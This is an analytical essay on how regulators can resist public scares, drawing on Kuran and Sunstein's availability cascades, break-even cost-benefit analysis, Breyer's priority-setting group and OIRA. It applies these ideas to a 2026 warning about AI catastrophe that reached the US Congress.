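# Protecting AI regulation from public scares: cost-benefit review, insulated experts and priority-setting bodies

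## Public scares and risks without a record

Governments regulate dangers to life and health, from contaminated water to unsafe aircraft, and in a democracy the public's fears influence which dangers officials act on. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that these fears can reinforce themselves until a government spends heavily on a hazard that is small or imaginary. They wanted institutions that would slow such scares, including cost-benefit review and scientific peer review. Artificial intelligence is a hard case for their proposal because the worst harm that people fear from it has never happened, so there are no statistics on it. Officials who demand evidence before they act may hold off a baseless panic, but they may also delay the response to a real catastrophe.

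In September 2026 the US Congress faced a warning about AI that neither supporters nor critics could check against an earlier case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, though one senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). A few days later the Speaker of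 the House signalled that the chamber would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### How a scare feeds itself

People usually judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of a case, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) pointed out in *Availability* that this usually works well, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But other influences also affect recall, so people err in predictable directions. *Availability* (Read the Sequences) recounts a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease does, and that homicide is more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents,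 and suicide was twice as common as homicide. People likely thought homicide was more common because they talk more about murders.

The same shortcut can also make a danger seem smaller than it is. In an example from Kuran and Sunstein, a person who knows nobody with AIDS may underestimate how many people have it.

Subjects in laboratory studies of this kind mostly answer alone, but outside the laboratory people hear one another's views. One possible result is an informational cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Suppose that three neighbours, A, B and C, become convinced that a waste dump is spreading cancer. D has never tested the water, but she reasons that three friends cannot all be wrong, and joins them. E then sees four believers and joins too. Borrowing a view is sensible when checking it would take weeks, but D and E have added no evidence, so the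 whole street can become certain because of whatever A first heard. Because the belief rests on so little evidence, it can also collapse after a small shock.

The other is a reputational cascade, in which people say what is safe to say. This time C privately doubts the story but endorses it anyway, so that nobody will think him stupid or callous. An experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch suggests how strong this pressure can be. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. Two of the three were plainly wrong, but a third of the subjects gave a wrong answer after planted participants had all given it. When a single planted participant disagreed with the others, the rate of wrong answers fell below 1%.

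Kuran and Sunstein linked the two processes to the availability heuristic. D hears A, B and C all sounding alarmed, doesn't know that C is pretending, and becomes sincerely afraid. Each new voice makes the danger easier to bring to mind and so makes it seem more likely, which leads more people to voice alarm. Meanwhile, the remaining doubters find fewer people to share their doubts with. This is an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a belief spreads because it seems truer the more often people voice it. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start one "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and many of them believe everything they say.

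Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company put more than 21,000 tons of waste into an abandoned canal, and houses and a school later went up around the site. In 1978, after frightening stories in the local newspaper, a resident named Lois Gibbs began to organise her neighbours. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency that August, and President Carter did the same within days. In 1980 an expert panel reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings made almost no difference. The state had already agreed to move 239 families, Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more, and Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to spend on waste sites over five years.

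In Kuran and Sunstein's reading of the later studies, nobody ever proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. The case shows that a cascade can lead to a national law, but not how often that happens. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' tendency to be swayed by vivid cases.

Kuran and Sunstein thought that some cascades do good. A campaign can draw attention to a hazard that the public has neglected, even when the campaigners simplify or exaggerate. Silence can also spread. If people who warn about global warming are seen as fanatics, others who share the worry will keep it to themselves, and the problem will look smaller than it is. Kuran and Sunstein call the resulting mistakes "unavailability errors" and accept that they can lead to many deaths. People can therefore respond to the same facts with very different levels of fear. When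 the two were writing, most people in France accepted nuclear power, while many Americans dreaded it. The level of public worry is weak evidence of how large a danger is.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A regulator who distrusts public feeling will look for firmer evidence. The best is actuarial data, which are records of past events that can be used to estimate how often similar events will happen. Insurers use such data to price car insurance. Much less is known about many other hazards, and it matters a good deal how much less.

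In the strict sense, risk means that analysts know both what can happen and how probable it is. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, gives the example of asbestos since 1965, when it was already known which diseases asbestos caused and how likely they were.

Under bounded uncertainty, analysts know that the probability lies within some range, but not where. Suppose a solvent will kill between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the people who breathe it. If 5 million people do, between 100 and 500 will die. Analysts can still use that range to judge a rule, because a rule that would be worthwhile at 100 deaths is worthwhile across the whole range.

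Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921, is a situation in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities. The agency's example is adding antibiotics to animal feed. From 1969, officials feared that the drugs would stop working in people, but they had no probability for that outcome.

Ignorance is a more extreme case, in which nobody has thought of the harm. Before 1974, nobody had thought of the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, do to the ozone layer, so no analyst could have included ozone loss in a calculation at any probability.

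The borders between these categories are not sharp. A range of 1% to 99% is technically bounded uncertainty, but the bounds rule out almost nothing, and knowledge of a hazard can improve with research. People's instincts do not make up for a missing record. Kuran and Sunstein list the traits that make a risk more or less tolerable to ordinary people, and an unprecedented danger has traits of both kinds. It is frightening because it is new and poorly understood, but its lack of accidents so far makes it easier to tolerate.

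### Putting a price on prevention

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's expected gains and losses, usually in money. It has long been official practice in the United States. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes presidential orders that generally require agencies to quantify a rule's costs and benefits and to show, as far as the law permits, that the benefits justify the costs. The orders also let agencies consider values that are hard to measure, such as dignity and fairness.

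To weigh deaths against dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. The figure does not put a price on any particular person. A rule that lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people prevents ten expected deaths, but nobody will ever know whose lives it saved. The US figure was about $9 million when *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014) appeared. By that benchmark, some rules look like bargains and others look wasteful. Kuran and Sunstein cited safety rules for steering columns and space heaters that cost about $100,000 for each life saved, and rules on certain carcinogens that cost well over $10 million per life.

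All this works when analysts know the probabilities. When an important number is missing, an agency can use break-even analysis to work out how large that number would have to be for the rule's benefits to justify its costs. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example of Sunstein's in which a project will bring $60 million in benefits at a cost of $55 million and will also kill a thousand sea otters. Nobody knows what an otter is worth, but because the benefits exceed the costs by $5 million, the project stops being worthwhile only if an otter is worth at least $5,000, and people can sensibly debate whether it is.

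With a possible disaster the missing number is usually a probability. A rule that lowers the chance of a loss is worth, on average, the reduction in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. It breaks even when that product equals its cost, which gives:

required reduction in probability = cost of the rule / loss if the event occurs

Cost and probability must cover the same period. If a dam's collapse would kill 100 people, the loss at $9 million a life is $900 million, leaving property aside. To break even, an inspection programme that costs $9 million has to lower the chance of collapse by 9/900, or one percentage point, over the years it covers.

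Whether it can do so depends on the dam's initial chance of failing, which the formula leaves out. If that chance were only 0.5%, no inspection could reduce it by a full percentage point, and the programme would fail the test. If engineers know that the chance is between 2% and 5%, and that inspection would halve it, the reduction is at least one point and the programme passes. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, accordingly found break-even analysis most useful when an agency can identify a lower or an upper bound. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agency can still calculate a break-even figure but has nothing to compare it with.

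Very large losses make this worse. A rule that costs $1 billion and guards against a loss of $10 trillion needs to lower the probability of that loss by only 1 in 10,000 to justify its cost. An advocate will say it does at least that much, a sceptic will ask for proof that it does anything, and without a record neither can show the other to be wrong. Some theorists would then stop looking for probabilities and apply maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

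### Insulation, and from whom

These judgements are usually made under pressure. Insulation means rules that shield officials from outside pressure, but the term is vague unless the source of the pressure is specified. Kuran and Sunstein were thinking of the public. They wanted to protect regulators from "sudden and intense mass calls for immediate action", partly so that regulators could work on serious risks that the public was ignoring. An example of this kind of insulation is giving regulators time to finish a scientific review before they have to answer a petition.

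A law can insulate officials from the president by setting fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. Insulating them from the legislature, which votes on the budget and summons officials to hearings, might involve funding that does not depend on a yearly vote. Insulating them from industry requires different rules, such as a ban on holding shares in the companies they regulate.

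An agency can have one of these protections without the others, and sometimes one protection weakens another. Fees from companies, for example, free an agency from the yearly budget vote but may leave it dependent on the companies. In September 2026, officials protected only from the public could have ignored the uproar on X, but they would still have answered to a president who had called the danger a hoax.

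The capture theory of regulation explains what regulators do by the strength of the groups that lobby them, measured for instance in money and votes. Kuran and Sunstein reply that a weaker group can win by setting off a cascade. This reply is awkward for them because, if it is right, shielding officials only from the public takes away the weaker group's best means of winning without limiting the stronger group's lobbying.

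### Two ways of being wrong

A government can make the mistake of regulating in response to a false alarm or of giving too little weight to a real risk. Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about false alarms, and Love Canal shows how long their effects can last. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites, and Americans still ranked such sites among the country's worst environmental problems. Spending money and attention on a minor hazard leaves less for problems such as asthma or cancer.

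The two errors also differ in how visible their costs are. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, soon felt and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and later. A company that pays for a needless rule knows it and complains, but most people who will be hurt in thirty years by a missing rule do not know it yet. Any review that gives more weight to costs that can be counted will therefore tend to guard better against false alarms than against missed risks.

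The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but the agency dates reliable knowledge of the probabilities from 1965. The statistics came from people who fell ill after breathing the dust during those 67 years. If a hazard could do its worst the first time, that kind of record would not exist until after the disaster.

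## The reforms Kuran and Sunstein proposed in 1999

Even when there is a record of a hazard, officials need time to consult it before they act. To give them that time, Kuran and Sunstein sketched seven reforms, none in much detail. These included changes to Congress, the executive branch and the courts, along with two measures aimed at what the public hears. They compared the whole set to "circuit breakers". The US system already has some, since both chambers of Congress must agree to a bill and the president can veto it. Kuran and Sunstein thought these checks were too weak now that modern communications could spread alarm much faster.

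### Cooling the public argument

The most contentious proposal targets the people who start scares. By 1999 twelve states had product defamation laws, most of which let producers of perishable food sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about it. Texas beef producers had recently sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because they had no evidence that she had knowingly said anything false.

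Laws that threaten damages make it more expensive to set off a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein doubted that rebuttals alone would be enough, because a television station that stops to check a frightening story loses viewers to a rival that doesn't, and anyone who defends a suspect product may hurt their own reputation. They also saw that such laws could scare people out of reporting real hazards. They claimed only that the laws seemed at least as likely to do good as harm.

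Their other measure for the public was a Risk Information Site, a central website listing hazards with the probability of each, or a range of probabilities. The top layer would be simple enough for a high-school student, and readers could click through to more technical layers. Where scientists disagreed, the site would set out both cases, and where no credible test existed, its operators or another body would start one at once. Kuran and Sunstein preferred a private operator, modeled on the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, because they expected a government one to have more trouble staying nonpartisan.

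The site would counter both kinds of cascade. In the waste-dump example, D could look up what chemists had found instead of relying on her neighbours. The site would also post the results of anonymous surveys next to those of surveys that were not anonymous. If the results differed, C, who was faking his alarm, could see that other people were faking theirs.

### Checks inside government

Members of Congress have to answer frightened voters quickly, and each committee deals only with its own subject. Members also rarely say in public how much a law spends to save a statistical life, which encourages voters to think of every life as priceless. Kuran and Sunstein proposed a single committee with power over both risk statutes and their funding. It would rank risks across the whole government, publicise misspent funds and start legislation to reallocate them. Its hearings would slow the process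 and let Congress "strike when the iron is cold", a phrase they borrowed from earlier writers. They expected lobbyists to press the committee hard, but hoped that a published ranking would provoke counter-lobbying from people who stood to lose.

Kuran and Sunstein supported requiring agencies to do some form of cost-benefit analysis, as a "common-sensical brake" on rules that would do little good. Such analysis can also favour regulation, and it amply justified phasing out lead, although the case for removing asbestos was mixed. They did not want it to settle every decision, and they denied that economic efficiency was the only good reason to regulate.

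Cost-benefit review is a weaker check on public scares when honest analysts can reach very different estimates. In *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004), the law professor Amy Sinden examined the federal limit on arsenic in drinking water, which Sunstein had also studied. Reasonable assumptions put the benefits anywhere from $13 million, far below the costs, to $3.4 billion, far above them. Sinden argued that with such a wide range, the analysis will favour whoever can afford the best-credentialed economist and will hide a political choice behind numbers. If so, requiring cost-benefit review may protect an agency from public pressure but leave it more exposed to industry. The range could easily be wider for a hazard that has never harmed anyone than for a familiar poison like arsenic.

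Kuran and Sunstein proposed peer review, in which informed outsiders would check the evidence behind a rule. At Love Canal, a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and somebody leaked it before reviewers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had examined it. The *New York Times* put the study on its front page, and scientists discredited it only later. Kuran and Sunstein saw advantages in letting reviewers stay anonymous, because a scientist who publicly questions a popular fear risks the same disapproval as anyone else.

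Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviewed agencies' rules, authority over priorities as well as cost-benefit balancing. Under Presidents Reagan and Bush, OIRA had made agencies reconsider individual rules that looked inefficient or excessive, but President Clinton had played down that role. Under the proposal, OIRA's experts would check whether alarming studies could be replicated, publicise mistakes in popular beliefs and compare American policy with other countries'. If OIRA could not be strengthened, Kuran and Sunstein would have accepted something like the group of risk managers that Justice Stephen Breyer had proposed.

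Federal judges can already strike down agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Kuran and Sunstein wanted them to ask whether an agency could plausibly show that its rule did "more good than harm". In 1991 an appeals court overturned a ban on asbestos in brake parts, partly because the EPA had not considered evidence that the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. Judges could apply this test without working out whether a cascade lay behind the rule. But the test gives them little power over a rule that Congress has ordered, and Superfund, the most expensive result of the Love Canal scare, was an act of Congress.

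### Three scares replayed

Kuran and Sunstein applied their proposed reforms to three then-recent episodes. One was the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread, though none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed new airport security measures within 45 days, and Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. The measures directly cost taxpayers about $400 million a year, and their full cost apparently exceeded $6 billion.

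Kuran and Sunstein thought that most of these measures would have failed a cost-benefit test. The measures might even have increased deaths, because expensive and inconvenient flights lead some travellers to drive, which is much more dangerous. Similar reasoning had already helped defeat a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats.

Two years after the article appeared, on September 11, 2001, hijackers used four airliners to kill almost 3,000 people. Anyone who had used earlier attacks on airliners to estimate the danger would have put it far too low. But the attack doesn't prove that the 1996 measures were worth their price, since they failed to stop it.

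Another episode involved Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the trees longer. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, concluded from early animal test results that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Many schools stopped serving apples, and Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. By then the manufacturer had agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States.

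Kuran and Sunstein argued that peer review and cost-benefit analysis would have exposed the exaggeration, and that officials with better information could have reassured parents more forcefully. They admitted that growers might still have given up Alar before any review was finished. They also mentioned two scientists who thought the alarm was based on solid science. The growers sued over the broadcast and lost because the judge concluded that they could not prove the statements false. An AI company that sued over a prediction of catastrophe would have a harder case, because no court could test the prediction and a sincere forecast is not a known falsehood.

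Kuran and Sunstein suggested that, in the case of Love Canal, their proposed congressional committee might have limited the size of Superfund and freed money to fight cancer and asthma.

All of this is conjecture about the past, not evidence that the reforms would work. Kuran and Sunstein chose the three episodes as good illustrations of wasteful scares, then tested their remedies on the same three, knowing how each had turned out. In two of the episodes, expert review did take place and changed very little. At Love Canal, the expert panel's findings did not prevent further relocations. The EPA published its lower estimate for Alar while the product was still on sale, but the manufacturer withdrew it anyway. The reforms therefore depend on reviews that arrive sooner and are more widely trusted, and the three cases give little guidance on how to achieve that.

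### Neglected dangers and overconfident experts

Kuran and Sunstein wanted OIRA to keep small risks from consuming huge sums, and also to make sure that major risks received attention. People tend to overlook the second aim. Kuran and Sunstein justified a stronger office by the dangers of "availability (and unavailability) cascades". In an unavailability cascade, silence about a real danger spreads.

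In the late 1980s, the EPA compared the public's ranking of environmental problems with that of its own experts, a project Sunstein (2001) describes in *The Laws of Fear*. The public's top health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated high. Indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, came last with the public, but the experts rated both high. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list. An office with the powers Kuran and Sunstein proposed could have moved money towards radon.

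Most of Kuran and Sunstein's proposals would not have helped with dangers that nobody was talking about, because defamation suits, peer review and court challenges begin only after somebody has raised an alarm or written a rule. Only two bodies in their plan, the congressional committee and OIRA, could take up such a danger.

They would also have to rely on experts, but Kuran and Sunstein conceded in a footnote that when outcomes are especially hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who understand how little they know. Scientists also have biases and agendas. Experts could measure radon, but the argument for trusting them over the public is much weaker for an unprecedented danger from AI. An overconfident expert could be too sure that the technology is safe or too sure that it will end in disaster.

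### Mistakes of fact or differences of value

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein restated the case for insulated experts and cost-benefit analysis. The best-known objection came from a group led by the law professor Dan Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), they argued that Sunstein had overlooked cultural cognition, people's tendency to form views about risk that reflect and reinforce their idea of a good society.

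Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) contrasts two accounts of public fear. In the "irrational weigher" account, which Kahan associates with Sunstein among others, people lack the time and information to weigh costs against benefits, so they rely on feelings and shortcuts and make predictable errors. In the "cultural evaluator" account, people often ask whether a law against some activity would affirm or denigrate their values, and fear helps them work out their position. Two neighbours might accept the same figures on handgun deaths and still disagree about whether handguns are a menace, because one sees a gun as a sign of self-reliance and the other as a sign of aggression.

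In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan pointed out that the disputes over climate change, gun control, nuclear power and the HPV vaccine divide the public itself. If ignorance caused most disputes over risk, they would usually set experts against the public. Kahan and colleagues concluded that when officials replace public fears with expert calculations, they correct some errors but also detach the law from citizens' views of the society they want.

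In a published reply, which Kahan quotes in the Cultural Cognition Project post, Sunstein accepted that it is undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but thought it "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". He argued that when culture leads people to a false belief about a risk, the cause is largely the same limited reasoning that produces other mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade experts' assessments too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's perceptions as faulty reasoning.

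Part of this disagreement can be tested. If Sunstein is right, people who reason more carefully should agree more with the experts and with one another. Over the following decade, Kahan and his co-authors found instead that the people who scored highest on measures of reflective thinking were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. These surveys show a correlation, and this summary of them is Kahan's own. Still, they give some reason to doubt that opponents will agree more if they have time for calmer thought, which several of the 1999 reforms would provide.

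Kuran and Sunstein had already conceded that regulatory priorities could depend partly on people's values. Even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, they wrote, the government would not automatically have to put bicycles first, because people may have well-considered reasons for finding one risk less acceptable than another.

The critics were less clear about what institutions to build. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Risk regulation* (2006) judged their review stronger as a critique than as an institutional plan. Kahan and colleagues acknowledged that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that cost-benefit analysis keeps a bitter contest between ways of life out of the law.

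Sunstein's reply is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe than to Alar. Officials can ignore an error of fact only if somebody knows the fact. The EPA could compare the claim about Alar with data from animal tests, but nobody has comparable data on the chance that AI will kill everyone, and people who work on the technology disagree about it. How much of that risk to accept for AI's benefits is a question of values, which expertise in machine learning doesn't settle. Other disputes about AI are factual. Researchers can test, for example, whether a particular model can give a novice useful help with making a weapon.

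### Scientific panels on AI

Two international projects already do part of what Kuran and Sunstein wanted from peer review and the Risk Information Site. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025. The 30 nations at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, commissioned it, and 96 experts produced it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published an update in October 2025 to cover advances in AI capabilities.

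The other is a United Nations panel. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 members serve until February 2029 and report every year, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. The 59-page report covers AI's dangers as well as its benefits and how unequally countries may share them, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

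Both projects bring in a wide range of experts, but trust is a problem for the UN panel. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States was one of the two against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The American officials who would most need a shared set of facts therefore work for a government that opposed the panel supplying them.

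Neither project is quick enough to interrupt a scare. Coxon's post about AI reached Congress within days, while the UN panel reports once a year and the first update to the safety report took about nine months. A summary can also push politicians to act faster. When the UN panel's report appeared, Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a UN statement that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay. Kuran and Sunstein wanted major risks to receive attention, so they might not have objected to the urgency. But a body that people associate with a call to action may find it harder to persuade them that a later alarm is false.

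It is harder to decide what a risk site should post about AI, since there is no agreed probability of catastrophe. The site could post a range. Suppose that expert estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and that a proposed rule would remove a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. The rule would then lower the probability of catastrophe by between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. If the rule needs a reduction of 1 in 10,000 to break even, the low estimate is a thousand times too small and the high estimate is ten times more than enough. The range would accurately reflect the experts' disagreement, but an official could not use it to decide whether to adopt the rule.

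The site could average the experts' estimates, but a single number would look more certain than the judgements behind it. Experts read one another's forecasts, so 96 similar answers are not 96 independent pieces of evidence. Readers who know less than the experts would have a reason to adopt the average, and the website could itself start an informational cascade.

The anonymous surveys look more promising. A survey of staff at AI companies could show whether they believe Coxon's prediction, as Coxon said they do, though it couldn't settle whether the prediction is right. Anonymity would protect employees who play down their fears to keep their jobs and those who exaggerate them because their colleagues expect it. A survey of Congress might be just as useful, since the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would only say so anonymously.

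A site could also post test results showing what AI systems can do, how often their safeguards fail and which questions nobody has tested. AI companies hold much of that evidence. According to UN News, developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology, and the UN panel wants stronger independent evaluation. Alar's manufacturer had also run its own animal study, but the EPA could review the evidence and reach a different estimate. Kuran and Sunstein wanted new tests to start at once, but for AI the site's operators would need access to the companies' models. Without it, they would have to post the companies' own results or leave the entry blank, and readers might take a blank entry to mean that there was little to worry about.

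## Breyer's central risk group and the bodies closest to it

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and a year later a Supreme Court justice, called for a group of officials who could move staff and money from small hazards to large ones. A risk website can inform people but cannot do this. Breyer's group is the model for a priority-setting body, which here means an office that ranks risks across agencies and steers money and attention towards the largest.

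### Three faults and a vicious circle

Breyer thought most regulators were intelligent and meant well, and he approved of most of what the EPA did. He criticized the pursuit of small risks, mainly of cancer, in which he saw three recurring faults.

One problem Breyer described was tunnel vision, in which an agency concentrates so hard on its own task that it overlooks the cost. His example was a court case about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. According to *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a review of Breyer's book by his fellow judge Williams, a private party had already agreed to clean the soil until children could safely eat it on 70 days a year. The EPA wanted another $9.3 million spent to raise that to 245 days. No children lived nearby, and at least half of the chemicals would have been gone by 2000 anyway.

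Another fault Breyer identified was random agenda selection, in which publicity and chance decide which hazards an agency works on. His evidence included the fact that the public and the EPA's experts ranked risks differently. He also complained that the federal government had no detailed list ranking health and safety risks.

The last was inconsistency. Agencies put very different values on a life and overlooked the harm their own rules could do. The EPA once proposed limits on sewage sludge that it expected to save one life every five years. The limits would also have led people to burn more waste, killing two people a year, ten times the number saved.

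Breyer blamed these faults on a circle that links public fear, Congress and uncertain science. The United States had about 26,000 waste dumps, and roughly half of all places have above-average cancer rates, so many dumps will be near high cancer rates by coincidence. When a few of these cases make the news, they look like proof that dumps cause cancer. Congress responds with strict laws, some of which ban an activity if the EPA misses a deadline for regulating it. The EPA then has to fill gaps in the science with assumptions. For instance, if a dose gives cancer to 50 rats in 100, the agency assumes that a thousandth of the dose, adjusted for body size, will give cancer to 50 people in 100,000. Nobody can check this directly, so the resulting rule looks arbitrary, the public trusts the agency less, and Congress tightens the law again.

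Kuran and Sunstein explain how fear spreads from one person to another in a cascade. Breyer's circle also includes the government's response, which can frighten people further even after the original story has faded.

### A small group with a wide remit

Breyer's remedy began with a new career path for civil servants. They would work in several agencies in turn and learn how each one regulated, and some would then join a small central group. Zubler's (1994) review of the book, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, describes the group as much like OIRA but with more authority, staff and scientists. It would coordinate the agencies' programmes and set an agenda for all of them. Kuran and Sunstein read the proposal as also letting the group divert resources from small problems to large ones.

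Breyer hoped that people would come to trust the group as they saw it succeed. His precedent was the American military, which had kept the public's confidence while other institutions lost it. He did not expect education to correct the public's mistakes, because he thought it hard to make "the normal human mind grapple with this inhuman type of problem".

The group's members would have some protection from the public and from congressional committees, but Breyer wanted to put them in the White House budget office, which answers to the president. Zubler noted that Congress already suspected that office of being the president's political tool, and that this suspicion might be making the vicious circle worse. Breyer hoped that a career staff would be less partisan. Williams thought Breyer's book almost completely neglected interest groups, and he doubted that even a brilliant team of technocrats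 could neutralise them.

Kuran and Sunstein gave a democracy more room than Breyer did to depart from the experts' ranking, though they described this disagreement as perhaps only one of emphasis. Unlike Breyer, they still hoped to inform the public through their website. They would have let a "Breyer Group" publish its findings, demand consistency from agencies and recommend changes to laws and budgets. They were more tentative about letting it move resources on its own authority.

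### What does it cost to save a life?

Breyer bases much of his case on comparing what different rules cost per life saved. In his book, a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins costs about $100,000 per life, and an EPA rule on hazardous waste costs $4.2 billion. In *Building a Better Bureaucrat* (1995), Stein cites two more of Breyer's figures. Some screening and vaccination programmes might save a life for $50,000 to $70,000, while labour unions bargain over safety as if a life were worth $5 million to $6 million. If the figures are right, moving money from the expensive rules to the cheap programmes would save many lives.

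The best-known table of this kind is in *A Review of the Record* (1986), by John Morrall, an economist at OIRA. Morrall compared 44 federal rules and found costs from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved, with a third of the rules above $100 million. He called the result "a modest attempt to fill the gap". Scholars and politicians quoted the table for years.

In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive rules on Morrall's list had never taken effect, often because the agency itself had decided that they cost too much. Morrall had also replaced some of the agencies' estimates of risk with lower ones, and he had discounted future lives by 10% for each year before a rule would save them. Discounting reduced the number of lives that a workplace arsenic limit would save from 11.7 a year to about 0.35. Without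 these two adjustments, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved, within the usual range for the value of a statistical life at the time.

Morrall replied that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. An updated list of 76 rules still showed wide differences, and rules against accidents and heart disease did better than rules against cancer. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent office, later published a table of ten newer rules. One of them, an EPA rule on air pollution from oil refineries, had a net cost below zero, so rules against toxic substances are not always poor value for money.

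Heinzerling did not claim that her own figures were the true ones. It is partly a question of values whether to discount a life saved thirty years from now, and how far to trust a study of rats. A central group would have to answer both questions before it could rank risks, and its answers could change the ranking.

In an even more famous estimate, Tammy Tengs and John Graham at Harvard calculated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money from inefficient life-saving measures to efficient ones. Alternatively, it could save as many lives as it already did for $31 billion less. Graham called the status quo "statistical murder". Kuran and Sunstein quoted both estimates and offered their reforms as a way to achieve such gains.

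Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in Tengs and Graham's study had never come into force, so the study seemed to reallocate money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that she and Graham had assumed no spending at all on only 20 of the study's 185 measures, and that experts had told them some companies might take precautions without a rule. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling objected that companies were unlikely to adopt controls voluntarily when they cost millions of dollars per life saved, and that Tengs still had not said which measures the experts meant.

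More than half of the potential gain was in medical measures, such as advising patients to stop smoking. Less than 2% would have come from rearranging the EPA's spending. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs defended the basic finding that moving money towards more efficient measures would save lives. But she had told the Senate that the research was not an analysis of the regulatory system, which undercuts Kuran and Sunstein's use of the figure to argue for reforming regulation.

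The dispute weakens Breyer's evidence more than his idea. If most of the gains lie outside regulation, a group that oversees only regulators will miss them. Zubler criticised Breyer for including matters as remote from regulation as prenatal care, yet the group would probably need a remit that wide. It would also need a way to redirect savings. When an agency drops a rule, the companies that would have had to comply keep the savings, and no official can spend them on vaccines unless Congress raises a tax.

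### OIRA and the missing half of its job

No government has built quite what Breyer described, but OIRA comes closest. President Reagan's orders in the 1980s allowed it to review individual rules and the agencies' yearly plans. Its supporters expected it to restrain excessive rules, coordinate agencies and set priorities among them. Bagley and Revesz (2006) argue in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* that it did much to restrain rules but little to coordinate agencies.

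OIRA did little to coordinate agencies' work on shared risks such as lead. The EPA can regulate smelters or petrol, and the housing department can deal with old paint. An office that oversees both can work out which measure reduces exposure most cheaply, and whether the money would do more good against another pollutant. Bagley and Revesz suggest several reasons for OIRA's neglect of this work, including pressure from industry and the fact that cost cuts are easier to measure than better coordination.

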